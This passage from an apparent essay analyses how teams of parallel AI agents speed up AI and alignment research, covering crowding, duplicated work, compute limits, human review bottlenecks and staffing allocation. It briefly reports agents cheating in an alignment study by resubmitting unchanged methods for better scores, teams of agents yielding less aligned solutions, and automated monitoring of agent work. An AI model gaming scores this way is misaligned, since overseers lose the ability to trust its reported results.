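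Wu, Liu and colleagues shortened the critical path by changing how they trained the agents. Ordinarily, every subagent is rewarded or penalized for the team's final answer, even if its own report was misleading or another agent made the mistake. They had a separate model judge each report, so that subagents weren't rewarded for misleading reports when the team succeeded or penalized for useful ones when it failed. On a benchmark of difficult web searches, this raised accuracy by 2.5 percentage points and shortened the critical path by 24.5%, compared with training all the agents on the team's result.

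### Sixteen agents and one bug

Agents can also waste effort by working on the same part of a problem. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described a case in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Sixteen copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates code in the C language into instructions a computer can execute. They produced about 100,000 lines of code in two weeks for just under $20,000.

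No agent was in charge. Each agent chose its next task and claimed it by adding a small text file to a shared folder, so that the others would choose something else. This worked well while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, because each agent could take a different one. Later, each agent could work on getting a different small program to compile.

The arrangement stopped working when the sixteen agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Because the kernel was one large task, every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' changes, so the sixteen together achieved little more than one agent would have.

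Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler. In each test, GCC compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler handled the rest. If the kernel failed to run, the fault had to involve the files compiled by the new compiler, and further tests could narrow it down. This let different agents find different bugs.

Suppose 20 of a kernel's 1,000 files each expose a different bug in the new compiler. If every agent compiles the whole kernel, the first failure hides the other 19, so they all work on the same bug. If each agent instead compiles a random 50 files with the new compiler, on average one of those files will expose a bug. Sixteen agents that each found one of the 20 bugs at random would be working on about 11 different bugs.

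Carlini did not also give the job to one agent working alone, so the project does not show how much time the team saved. It does show that the number of agents with useful work can change quickly. Sixteen agents had plenty to do, then almost none did anything useful until a better test let them work productively again. That test is a small example of what Trammell calls parallelization technology. It relied on comparison with a finished compiler, and a group inventing a new kind of program would have no equivalent.

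Carlini also noticed that the agents often rewrote functions the program already had, so he assigned one agent to find and merge duplicate code.

### Do copies of a model have the same ideas?

The agents working on the kernel repeated one another because they all saw the same bug. Agents may also repeat one another when they choose their own tasks, because copies of a model tend to have similar ideas. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto had a language model propose 4,000 research ideas on each of several topics. After they removed ideas that closely resembled an earlier one, only about 200 per topic, or 5%, were left.

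If the model had been choosing at random from 200 equally likely ideas, its first 200 proposals would have included about 127 of them. The other 3,800 proposals would have added only the remaining 73. The model in that experiment is now old, and better instructions might have made its proposals more varied. But the arithmetic applies to any group of agents choosing from a limited set of ideas.

Using models from different companies may help less than one would expect. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of hundreds of models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among three wrong answers. More accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had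 built them. Mistakes on test questions are only indirect evidence about research ideas, but they suggest that a team of different models could still miss the same things.

Anthropic has measured how much agents doing alignment research repeat one another's work. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is 0 if the strong model does no better than the weaker one and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels. The agents worked in separate computing environments and shared findings on a forum.

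In one condition, all nine agents started without a suggested direction, and in the other each started with a different one. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the suggestions were deliberately vague. One agent might be told to use tools for examining a model's internal activity, and another to give some training examples more weight than others.

Without the suggestions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, particularly self-training, in which a model learns from labels it has produced itself. Wen and colleagues measured how evenly the agents were spread by having Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families and calculating the entropy of the distribution. The entropy is 3.2 bits if nine agents work on nine different families and zero if they all work on one. With seven agents on one family and one each on two others, it is about 1 bit, the same as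 for an even split between two families.

Agents with different starting directions stayed more spread out, made faster progress and finished with a higher score. Both conditions used nine agents, and the researchers compared them after equal numbers of agent-hours, so the difference isn't due to extra agents or running time. But each condition had only one team, so luck may have played a part.

A later Anthropic study appears to suggest the opposite. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 to each of ten problems, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief instead of correcting it). The agents proposed training methods for small models, tested them and posted the results to a shared forum and leaderboard. The variety of their methods stayed roughly flat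 or declined slightly while the scores kept rising. Across the ten problems, Chen and colleagues found no link between how broadly the agents explored and how well they did.

The researchers also tested whether human ideas made better starting points. They collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, and started a new run from each. These runs did no better than 30 others in which the agents chose their own direction.

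Both studies could be right. Chen and colleagues only observed how much variety arose, whereas Wen and colleagues changed it. The later agents also started with other agents' survey of published methods, which may have given them enough variety from the beginning. And giving a run a good idea is different from giving each agent a different idea, because five agents could all pursue the same human suggestion, however good it is.

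Variety is also more valuable early in a search than later. If nobody knows which of nine approaches will work, it makes sense to try them all. Once one is clearly ahead, nine agents may do better by all improving it in different ways, even though the entropy would then be zero.

### Sharing results and giving agents different roles

Agents can avoid repeating work if they know what the others have found, but the news may lead them all in the same direction. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *AREAL-RSI*, tested this with teams of four agents. The agents tried to speed up GPU kernels, small programs that run calculations on the chips used for AI. (They have nothing to do with the kernel of an operating system.)

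Four agents worked independently, shared their findings, or shared their findings and had different specialised roles. The researchers tested each arrangement on four kernels with two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna failed on one kernel under every arrangement, which left seven comparisons. The table shows the difference in running time between each finished kernel and the one that independent agents produced, so a negative number means the kernel ran faster.

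| Model and task | Sharing findings | Sharing findings, with roles |
|---|---|---|
| Astra, L1P63 | −9.0% | −10.3% |
| Astra, L2P71 | −13.0% | −25.7% |
| Astra, L3P10 | −16.3% | −27.5% |
| Astra, L3P19 | −0.6% | −1.9% |
| Luna, L1P63 | +30.9% | −12.1% |
| Luna, L2P71 | +13.4% | −25.0% |
| Luna, L3P19 | −10.6% | −20.3% |

Sharing helped Astra on all four kernels but made Luna's results worse on two of three. This may be because a weaker model is more likely to adopt another agent's finding without checking whether it applies to its own program.

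Combining sharing with roles gave the best result in all seven comparisons. If the three arrangements were equally good and the results independent, the chance of this would be about 1 in 2,200. No single result is reliable, however, because the researchers did not repeat the runs. Besides dividing the labour, each role came with its own background knowledge and procedures, which might have helped even an agent working alone.

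The system also limits which agents are told about an unsolved problem. When an agent has a problem it can't solve, the lead agent may bring in only one other agent to help, and can tell the rest once somebody has found a fix. This rule would have helped Carlini's agents more if one of them had found the bug first, but they all ran into it separately.

Zhou and colleagues also compared the full system with one agent working alone. Each agent had an hour, so the team had several times as much time in total, as well as a lead agent. With Luna, the team's kernels achieved an average speed-up of 2.30, compared with 1.74 for the single agent's. With Astra, the averages were 8.59 and 6.28, so the team's result was about a third higher in both cases. The researchers say this does not establish that the team uses computing more efficiently. They did not give the single agent the team's total budget,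 and it might have matched the team if it had worked for several hours.

### What one agent gains from a larger budget

The NanoGPT speedrun, a training contest, gives some idea of what a single agent can do with a larger budget. METR gave each agent up to $10,000 over five days and let it run experiments on 32 GPUs. The agents started from a program that people and a few AI systems had already improved 78 times.

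The two best agents, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, shortened training by about 1.5% and 1% respectively. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that each 1% improvement costs about $2,500 in human labour, so $10,000 would pay people to achieve about 4%. The agents were better value than people at small budgets, but Opus 4.8 fell behind after spending about $3,300 and GPT-5.5 after about $2,300. If a 1% improvement costs only $1,000 in human labour, Opus 4.8 fell behind after $120.

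For the newer models, each doubling of the budget brought a roughly equal gain. If each doubling shortens training by another 0.2%, going from $1,000 to $2,000 achieves as much as going from $10,000 to $20,000. At METR's estimate of human costs, the last $10,000 would then buy an improvement worth $500. The agents wasted some money on experiments, which made up about 70% to 90% of most runs' costs, but METR doubts that cheaper experiments would have improved the final result much.

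The returns diminished partly because the agents repeated themselves. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the program, mostly by trying different combinations of a few settings. The speedrun's maintainer said that the agents were "mostly fiddling with knobs", although he liked some of their ideas, particularly GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data.

The two agents mostly found different improvements. Both let training continue for longer after its scheduled end, but only Opus 4.8 gained by changing how the schedule divided training into stages, and only GPT-5.5 rewrote the data loading. If their separate changes worked together, a team with both models might have shortened training by about 2%. Two copies of GPT-5.5 would probably have found more of the same improvements as each other.

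In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) explain why a second copy of an agent may add little. They compare an agent to a robot that can pick apples only up to a certain height. The robot quickly picks the apples it can reach, and an identical robot can't reach any higher.

Suppose a program has 100 possible improvements, a model can find 40 of them, and each run has a 70% chance of finding each of those 40. The first run finds 28 on average, the second adds about 8, and the third adds two or three. However many times the model runs, it can't find more than 40 in total. A more capable model, or one that can find different improvements, might add far more than another hundred runs of the first model would.

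A linkpost for the note, *An Apple Picking Model for AI R&D*, makes the same point by saying that a pair of agents achieves less than a pair of people, even if a single agent can match a single person. It also estimated, from a rough interpretation of the available evidence, that agents in March 2026 could do about a month of professional work. The version Iyer quotes in *Does AI speed up research?* gives about a week.

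Newer models have made much more progress on another version of the speedrun. It allows changes to only a few parts of the program, such as the optimizer (the rule for updating the model), and counts training steps instead of seconds. Prime Intellect, a company that provides computing for AI training, made 153 runs with 18 models. The runs started from a program that needed 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. The table, based on Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, shows how much of that gap four of the models closed in their best runs.

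| Model | After 24 hours | At the end of the run | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 24% | 52% | 3.6 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days |

Extra time helped all four models, but the choice of model mattered more. Fable 5 achieved more in one day than GPT-5.6 Sol did in six. Fable 5 needed nearly nine times as long to double its first day's progress, partly because it had already made the easiest improvements. The figures overstate every model's typical performance, since each shows only the best of several runs.

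Prime Intellect reports that no run produced a fundamentally new method and that all the successful ingredients resembled published ones. The agents had no internet access, but some of those ingredients were probably in their training data. In its own experiments, METR found that models starting from an early version of the speedrun had already seen relevant material. Recovering known methods is easier than finding new ones, so these results may overstate how well the same agents would do on an unsolved problem.

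Agents have also beaten human results in the speedrun. In May, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reported that two agents had run about 10,000 experiments in two weeks, using about 14,000 GPU hours. One of them needed 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human baseline at the time. METR's history of the main speedrun lists four agent-assisted records. One of the agents involved noticed that the program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months. Patient checking may find such bugs, but nobody has disclosed the computing or the number of failed attempts behind these four records.

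### More attempts, more lucky scores

When many agents try many methods, some methods score well by chance. Suppose 150 training methods all have no effect, but each score has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The best of the 150 would still appear to beat the starting point by about 2.6 points, and the best of 15 would appear to beat it by about 1.7. Trying ten times as many methods would therefore look like progress even though none of them worked.

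METR, for example, found that two of the older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, seemed to speed up NanoGPT, but the gains disappeared when METR retested their final programs.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their comparison with people. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven problems that had both, after an average of 6.4 hours. But it was the best of about 150 methods, and the agents could learn from each result. The human researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not revise it. To guard against lucky scores, Chen and colleagues also tried the best methods on tests the agents had not optimized for. The top method for each of the ten problems still improved on the original model.

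Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4% of 1,601 records of agents' work because the agents had cheated, for instance by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a better score. A larger team would have more chances to do this. Anthropic has reported that teams of agents working towards a common goal produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents.

### Many experiments at once, or one after another?

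A developer with a budget of twelve experiments could run them all today, or run three a day for four days and use each day's results to choose the next three. This is the choice Scherer analysed for research projects, except that here the agents learn from their failures. Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *AIM*, built a system that runs a fixed total number of experiments and decides after each round how many ideas to try in the next.

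On ten programming and model-building tasks, the system reached the strongest rival's best score up to 3.1 times as fast. The two systems also differed in several other ways, including how they grouped ideas and checked the code, so the choice of how many experiments to run at once may explain only part of the speedup.

Choi and colleagues also show mathematically that trying a wide range of ideas is most useful when few of them are good. If 2 of 100 approaches would work, trying five different ones instead of one raises the chance of finding one that works from 2% to 10%, a fivefold increase. If 50 would work, the chance rises from 50% to 97%, which is only about double.

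None of these experiments gives a crowding exponent, because none measured how long groups of different sizes took to reach the same score. The closest claim comes from Wen and colleagues, who write that thousands of agents in parallel could, in principle, compress months of human research into hours.

Their own results suggest this would be difficult. Their nine agents reached a score of 0.97 in five days, which took about 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. Two of the researchers had spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached 0.23. If the agents' work divided perfectly, 800 agents could have done it in an hour. But a single training run could take almost two hours, and the agents learned from each run before choosing the next. If the best method depended on 20 runs in a row, each lasting an hour and a half, it would have taken at least 30 hours with any number of agents.

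Nine agents could test hundreds of ideas on small models within a week, but people had to do further work to find out whether one of those ideas would be useful on a large model. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's own training system, it improved the score by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect that they had not adapted the idea well, and they had tried only one way of getting the model to express its preferences.

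## What would still take time if AI research labour were plentiful?

A company with plenty of AI research labour could run more copies of a model, run each copy faster, or use a model with better judgement about what to try. More copies speed up work that can be split among them, but not a chain of thought in which each step depends on the last.

Suppose a project needs 12 months of thinking and 6 months of training runs, in alternating steps that each depend on the one before. Without faster thinking, it takes 18 months, whether one copy of the AI works on it or a million. If thinking becomes ten times as fast, it takes 1.2 months and the project takes 7.2. If thinking becomes a hundred times as fast, the project still takes about 6.1 months, because the training runs are no shorter.

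Better judgement can save experiment time as well. Suppose the 18 months consist of four attempts, each taking 3 months of thinking and 1.5 months of training, and each failure leads to the next attempt. A researcher who could tell from the start that two of them were dead ends would finish in 9 months without thinking any faster.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an attempt to measure this kind of judgement, using 129 moments at which a researcher at the company took a wrong turn while working with Claude. Several Claude models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which was given the outcome of the session, compared each proposal with what the researcher did. It rated the proposals from the best model of November 2025 as better 51% of the time, and those from the best model of April 2026 as better 64% of the time. Because Anthropic chose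 moments when a person had gone wrong, the figures don't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. The improvement between models is more informative, although a Claude judge may favour proposals like its own.

A model usually answers faster when more chips share each calculation, but each chip then spends more of its time idle. Suppose a company can run either 900 copies at normal speed or 100 copies at three times that speed, so the fast group does a third as much thinking in total. If experiments don't hold either group back and the crowding exponent is 0.5, both groups make progress at the same rate. At 0.3 the fast group is about 55% faster, and at 0.8 it is about half as fast. If the work is a single chain of thought, one fast copy finishes it in a third of the time that the 900 slow copies would take.

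### How close is such labour?

Almost all the evidence comes from the companies building AI. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that outsiders depend on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

By Anthropic's own count, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. In a sample week in July, safety work received about 12% of the computing power used for AI-driven research. If the agents were divided in the same proportion, about 3,600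 would have been working on safety.

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers may also have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so better models may not explain the whole increase.

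It is less clear how much faster research has become. Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that a later METR study found progress about twice as fast as before and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. On that estimate, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast, so the two findings may not conflict.

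They also use different baselines. METR compared October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when Anthropic's staff already had some AI help. METR warned that progress may have been unusually slow in part of that period and that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement. METR's central estimate is a doubling, but Anthropic redacted much of the best evidence, and nobody has shown that the faster pace will last.

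OpenAI's figures show a smaller change. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the company's rate of progress since August 2025 at 16.4 points a year on its internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. That is only about 17% higher than Epoch's own estimate of 14 points a year for the period since late 2024. OpenAI researchers' use of agents grew elevenfold between May and October, but some of the effect may not have appeared yet because new models take months to develop.

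### A company with one week

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland consider how much progress would speed up if AI systems did all the research by asking what would happen if researchers became slower. They compare three imaginary companies with the same total computing power.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
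| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | median at a leading AI company | mixed, as at a company that has hired quickly | equal to the world's 100 best |
| Nvidia H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people. They get 50 years of working time in one calendar year, but in each of those working years the company's chips do only a fiftieth of the computation they do in a calendar year.

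Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's entire output in a tenth of a year or less. He argues that gaining that much time, staff and talent should help about as much as losing it would hurt. He therefore expects AutomatedCorp to progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, and his best guess is 20 times.

Greenblatt allows for heavy crowding by using an exponent of 0.7 between SlowCorp and NormalCorp and 0.3 between NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp. At 0.3, 50 times as many researchers make progress only about 3.2 times as fast. If each of them also works 50 times as fast and nothing else holds them back, progress becomes about 160 times as fast. Ten million copies at human speed would do the same amount of thinking but make progress only about 10 times as fast. Greenblatt's guess that progress would be 20 times as fast therefore implies that other limits,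 probably computing power above all, remove about seven-eighths of the possible gain.

Cutting a year to a week could do more harm than extending it to 50 years would do good, partly because people need time to get started on a problem. Another reason is that AI companies have learned to work with their present mix of staff and computing power. Greenblatt compares this to growing wheat, where a farmer with a hundredth of the usual water would lose most of the crop but one with a hundred times as much would gain little.

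He replies by imagining aliens who do AI research 50 times as slowly as people. They could use the same arguments to conclude that working at human speed would hardly help them. He thinks we should expect the two changes to have similar effects unless we have evidence that human researchers happen to be near the point where extra speed stops helping. This is a reasonable way to check an intuition, but it relies on another intuition about how badly SlowCorp would do.

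Greenblatt also asks readers to ignore the fixed time that some experiments take, which is one of the main reasons research takes time, though the thought experiment does allow for a shortage of computing power. In the story, AutomatedCorp could spend five years training a model on 50,000 chips. A real company would have to complete the same run in about five weeks on 2.5 million chips, which may be impossible. In the 18-month example, researchers thinking 50 times as fast would experience the six months of training as 25 years.

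### Can more thinking make up for scarce computing power?

Researchers can save computing power by choosing experiments more carefully, testing ideas on smaller models or making their code more efficient. Anthropic routinely asks new Claude models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. But agents gained very little in METR's test on NanoGPT, which others had already improved many times. A leading company's main training code has probably had even more attention than NanoGPT.

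The dispute is whether such savings can continue when AI research labour grows enormously and computing power does not. Greenblatt points out that the computing power used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, and 2025. He takes this as evidence that research doesn't depend on a narrow balance between people and chips.

A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* replied that the important number is how many experiments a company can run on models nearly as large as its largest. If a company has 10,000 times as much computing power but its largest model also needs 10,000 times as much to train, it can run no more of these experiments than before. The commenter doubted that anyone could have developed reasoning models through experiments on models the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, because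 such small models could not have shown whether the methods worked.

Greenblatt thought it a bit implausible that results from large but not quite full-sized experiments would carry over so poorly. He also suggested that a company could focus on improving smaller models. These might use a thousand times less training compute, a loss he equated with slightly more than four years of algorithmic improvements, but the company could run many more experiments at the models' full size. The commenter agreed that this might work.

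The elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, plentiful labour can keep raising output even when computing power is fixed, but if it is below 1, the shortage of computing power eventually sets a limit. Estimates based on spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 give about 2.6 when the computing input is total computing power, but roughly zero when it is the number of near-frontier experiments. The data are too poor to decide between these estimates, because both rely on guesses about pay and assume that every company's research computing was the same multiple of its training computing in every year.

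OpenAI has also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. They apparently valued a given share of computing power more than the same share of colleagues, though people may not know how they would manage with less of either.

Even with unlimited computing power, copies of an AI system could not do tasks that the system itself cannot do. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to models in which enough first-year computer science students could replace an outstanding researcher. In Tadepalli's model, AI systems can do only a certain share of research tasks. If they can do half, people can concentrate on the other half and get twice as much of it done. More output on some tasks can also partly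 make up for less on others. With the degree of substitution Tadepalli assumes, unlimited AI labour raises research capacity at most about 6-fold when AI can do half the tasks, and about 370-fold when it can do 90%.

With fixed computing power and human staff, a self-sustaining acceleration requires models to become able to do more of the tasks and efficient enough that the same chips supply much more labour. Both happened fast enough in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of them, and existing estimates of how fast it improves differ about tenfold. The simulations leave out the computing power needed for experiments, so the true chance of a self-sustaining acceleration could be lower.

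### Waiting for people

In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. In a March survey, 130 of its research staff gave a median estimate that AI let them produce about four times as much. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat smaller, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR estimates a roughly twofold gain in the company's overall progress. The three figures measure different things, but they suggest that much of the extra code does not turn into faster progress.

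Research would still take time partly because somebody has to check the work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic, which calls this a case of Amdahl's law. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work agents appear to have finished at OpenAI can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

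Agents at Anthropic spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. At that rate, an agent in a ten-hour session works for two hours and waits for eight, so making it ten times as fast would shorten the session only to 8.2 hours. Somebody who supervises five agents, each needing attention in turn, could be busy all day while every agent waits most of the time, though agents may also wait because their supervisor is away. An engineer quoted in NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention".

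AI systems can take over some of the checking. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, which passes about 50 of the most serious cases to people. Nobody could read all 100,000, but this arrangement works only if the automated review picks the right 50. Anthropic also found that an automated Claude reviewer, though useful as a second check, would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website.

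In the invented deception agenda, the critical path takes 17 months. Suppose five of those months are spent waiting for training runs, tests on models and a trial in daily use. If AI researchers did the other 12 months' work ten times as fast, the project would take 6.2 months. If people then spent two weeks checking each of the first four results before anyone built on it, the project would take 8.2 months. Checking would take up about a quarter of that time, so there would be pressure to skip it. In alignment, people check results partly because they don't yet know whether to trust the AI systems that produced them.

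### Does new insight stay human?

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, argues that better agents cannot make human effort disappear as long as the work contains something new. In the model, a task consists of E decisions, and the agent cannot infer what people want for a share ν of them. People have to specify those decisions. They also have to check the agent's work, correct its mistakes and divide up the task, all in proportion to its size:

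human effort = (ν + checking + correcting + dividing) × E

Doubling the size of a task therefore doubles the human effort it takes. In Liang's simulations, 30% of the decisions are novel, and specifying each one takes one unit of effort. With a weak agent, people spend an average of 0.84 units per decision. With an agent that is more accurate and catches most of its own mistakes, they spend 0.36, of which 0.30 goes into specifying the novel decisions. Even a flawless agent that needed no checking could not reduce the total below 0.30.

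Liang calls this human share serial and compares it to the serial share in Amdahl's law. But effort can grow with the size of a task without being serial. The model treats the decisions as roughly independent, so ten people could make ten of them at once. When Liang extends the model to teams, a task 100 times as large takes only 10 times as long. The model therefore implies a limit on how much human effort a company can save, but it implies a limit on calendar time only if each decision depends on the one before.

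The argument also assumes that ν stays the same throughout a task. Liang thinks it is most likely to fail if agents learn as they work. Suppose an agent always needs help with its first decision, has a one-in-two chance of needing it with the second, one in three with the third, and so on. It would then need help about 7 times in 1,000 decisions and only about 14 times in a million. New models could also reduce ν between tasks. Liang treats this as a change in a constant, but cutting ν from 30% to 0.3% would save 99% of the effort of specifying decisions. That saving would matter more to anyone facing a deadline than whether effort still grew in proportion to the size of the task.

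Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said their own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. These accounts are recollections from a few people, and it is hard to tell who had an idea first in a long conversation. They suggest that people's share of the ideas is shrinking in pre-training but has not yet shrunk in safety monitoring.

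The agents in Chen and colleagues' alignment study did as well with their own ideas as with ideas from people. But they worked on well-defined, scored problems, where an agent can quickly find out whether an idea is good. OpenAI's researchers say agents still lack "research taste", although one of them had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

Anthropic argues that rapid progress may not require much human insight. New ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks and fix it, which Claude does well. This may be true of making AI more capable, but if Soares is right that alignment still lacks its basic concepts, the same labour would speed up alignment much less.

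An AI system that could find those concepts itself would remove the need for human insight, but the insights would still have to come in order. Faster copies of the system might complete each of Soares's rounds of new concepts in weeks instead of years, though people would still have to judge whether the concepts were sound.

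## How should people, money and AI labour be allocated when time is short?

Suppose a funder can divide 100 alignment researchers between two agendas, one that develops theory and one that tests existing models. She thinks theory is twice as valuable, meaning that one person working alone for a year would contribute twice as much on theory as on testing. If crowding is strong, she still shouldn't put everyone on theory, because the hundredth theorist would add less than the first tester.

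### The best split

In the simple model of crowding, where problems stay equally hard, L_i researchers who work on agenda i for T years produce:

value = v_i × T × L_i^λ

Here v_i is the value of one year's work by one researcher alone. The total across all agendas is highest when an extra researcher would add the same amount to each, because moving people around would then gain nothing. On agenda i, an extra researcher adds about λ × v_i × T × L_i^(λ−1). Setting these amounts equal gives the best staffing:

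L_i is proportional to v_i^(1/(1−λ))

If λ is 0.5, the power is 2, so an agenda that is twice as valuable gets four times the staff. The funder should put 80 people on theory and 20 on testing. If λ is 0.2, the power is 1.25 and theory gets 2.4 times as many staff as testing, or about 70 people to 30. Stronger crowding therefore favours a more even split. With no crowding, everyone should work on theory.

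Nobody knows λ well enough to say which split is best, but the funder would lose surprisingly little value by guessing wrong. The table shows the loss under three simple plans, compared with the best split.

| λ | Best split, theory to testing | Loss with everyone on theory | Loss with 80 to 20 | Loss with an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 70 to 30 | 24% | under 1% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 80 to 20 | 11% | none | 5% |
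| 0.75 | 94 to 6 | 2% | 2% | 12% |

Misjudging which agenda is more valuable loses more value. If testing turned out to be twice as valuable as theory and λ were 0.5, the 80 to 20 split would lose 20% of the possible value, while an even split would lose 5%.

The deadline, T, multiplies the value of every agenda equally, so it cancels out of the staffing formula. With two years left instead of eight, both agendas produce a quarter as much, but the best split of staff is the same. In this model, short timelines alone are no reason to move anyone from theory to testing.

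The formula gives a target for the whole field, not for each funder. Suppose 20 people already work on theory and 40 on testing, and a new funder can add 40 more. At an exponent of 0.5, the target is 80% theorists, so she should put all 40 on theory, which would still give the field only 60 theorists out of 100. If she split her own recruits 80 to 20, the field would end up with 52 theorists and 48 testers.

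The formula also assumes that the total value is the sum of the agendas' values. If theory and tests were each useless without the other, the total might be closer to the product of their values. An even split would then be best, regardless of λ and how much one theorist could do.

Agendas can also differ in how quickly they become crowded. Suppose theory has an exponent of 0.25 and testing 0.75, and a lone theorist contributes three times as much as a lone tester. The best number of testers is then the cube of the number of theorists, so a field of ten people should have two theorists and eight testers, and a field of 1,010 should have ten theorists and 1,000 testers. If AI systems were equally good at both kinds of work, a surge of AI labour should go almost entirely to testing.

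### Two years or eight

The deadline does affect the split if agendas take different amounts of time to get started. Suppose new testers need six months before they contribute, and new theorists need 18. For each agenda, the funder should then replace T with T minus the start-up time. The table again assumes that theory is twice as valuable as testing and that both agendas have an exponent of 0.5.

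| Deadline | Productive years of theory | Productive years of testing | Best split, theory to testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 0.5 | 1.5 | 31 to 69 |
| Eight years | 6.5 | 7.5 | 75 to 25 |

A long critical path can have an even larger effect. Suppose the theory produces nothing useful until four people have spent six years on a chain of steps. With two years left, nobody should start it. With eight years left, four people should start it, and they have only two years to spare. If they helped with the testing for the first three years, the theory would arrive a year late.

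The funder usually doesn't know the deadline. If two years and eight years are equally likely, and she can't move people later, the best split in the start-up example is 71 to 29. This is much closer to the eight-year plan than to the two-year one, because most of her expected progress comes from the eight-year case. But this assumes that a given amount of progress is worth the same whenever the deadline falls.

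### Preparing for an early deadline

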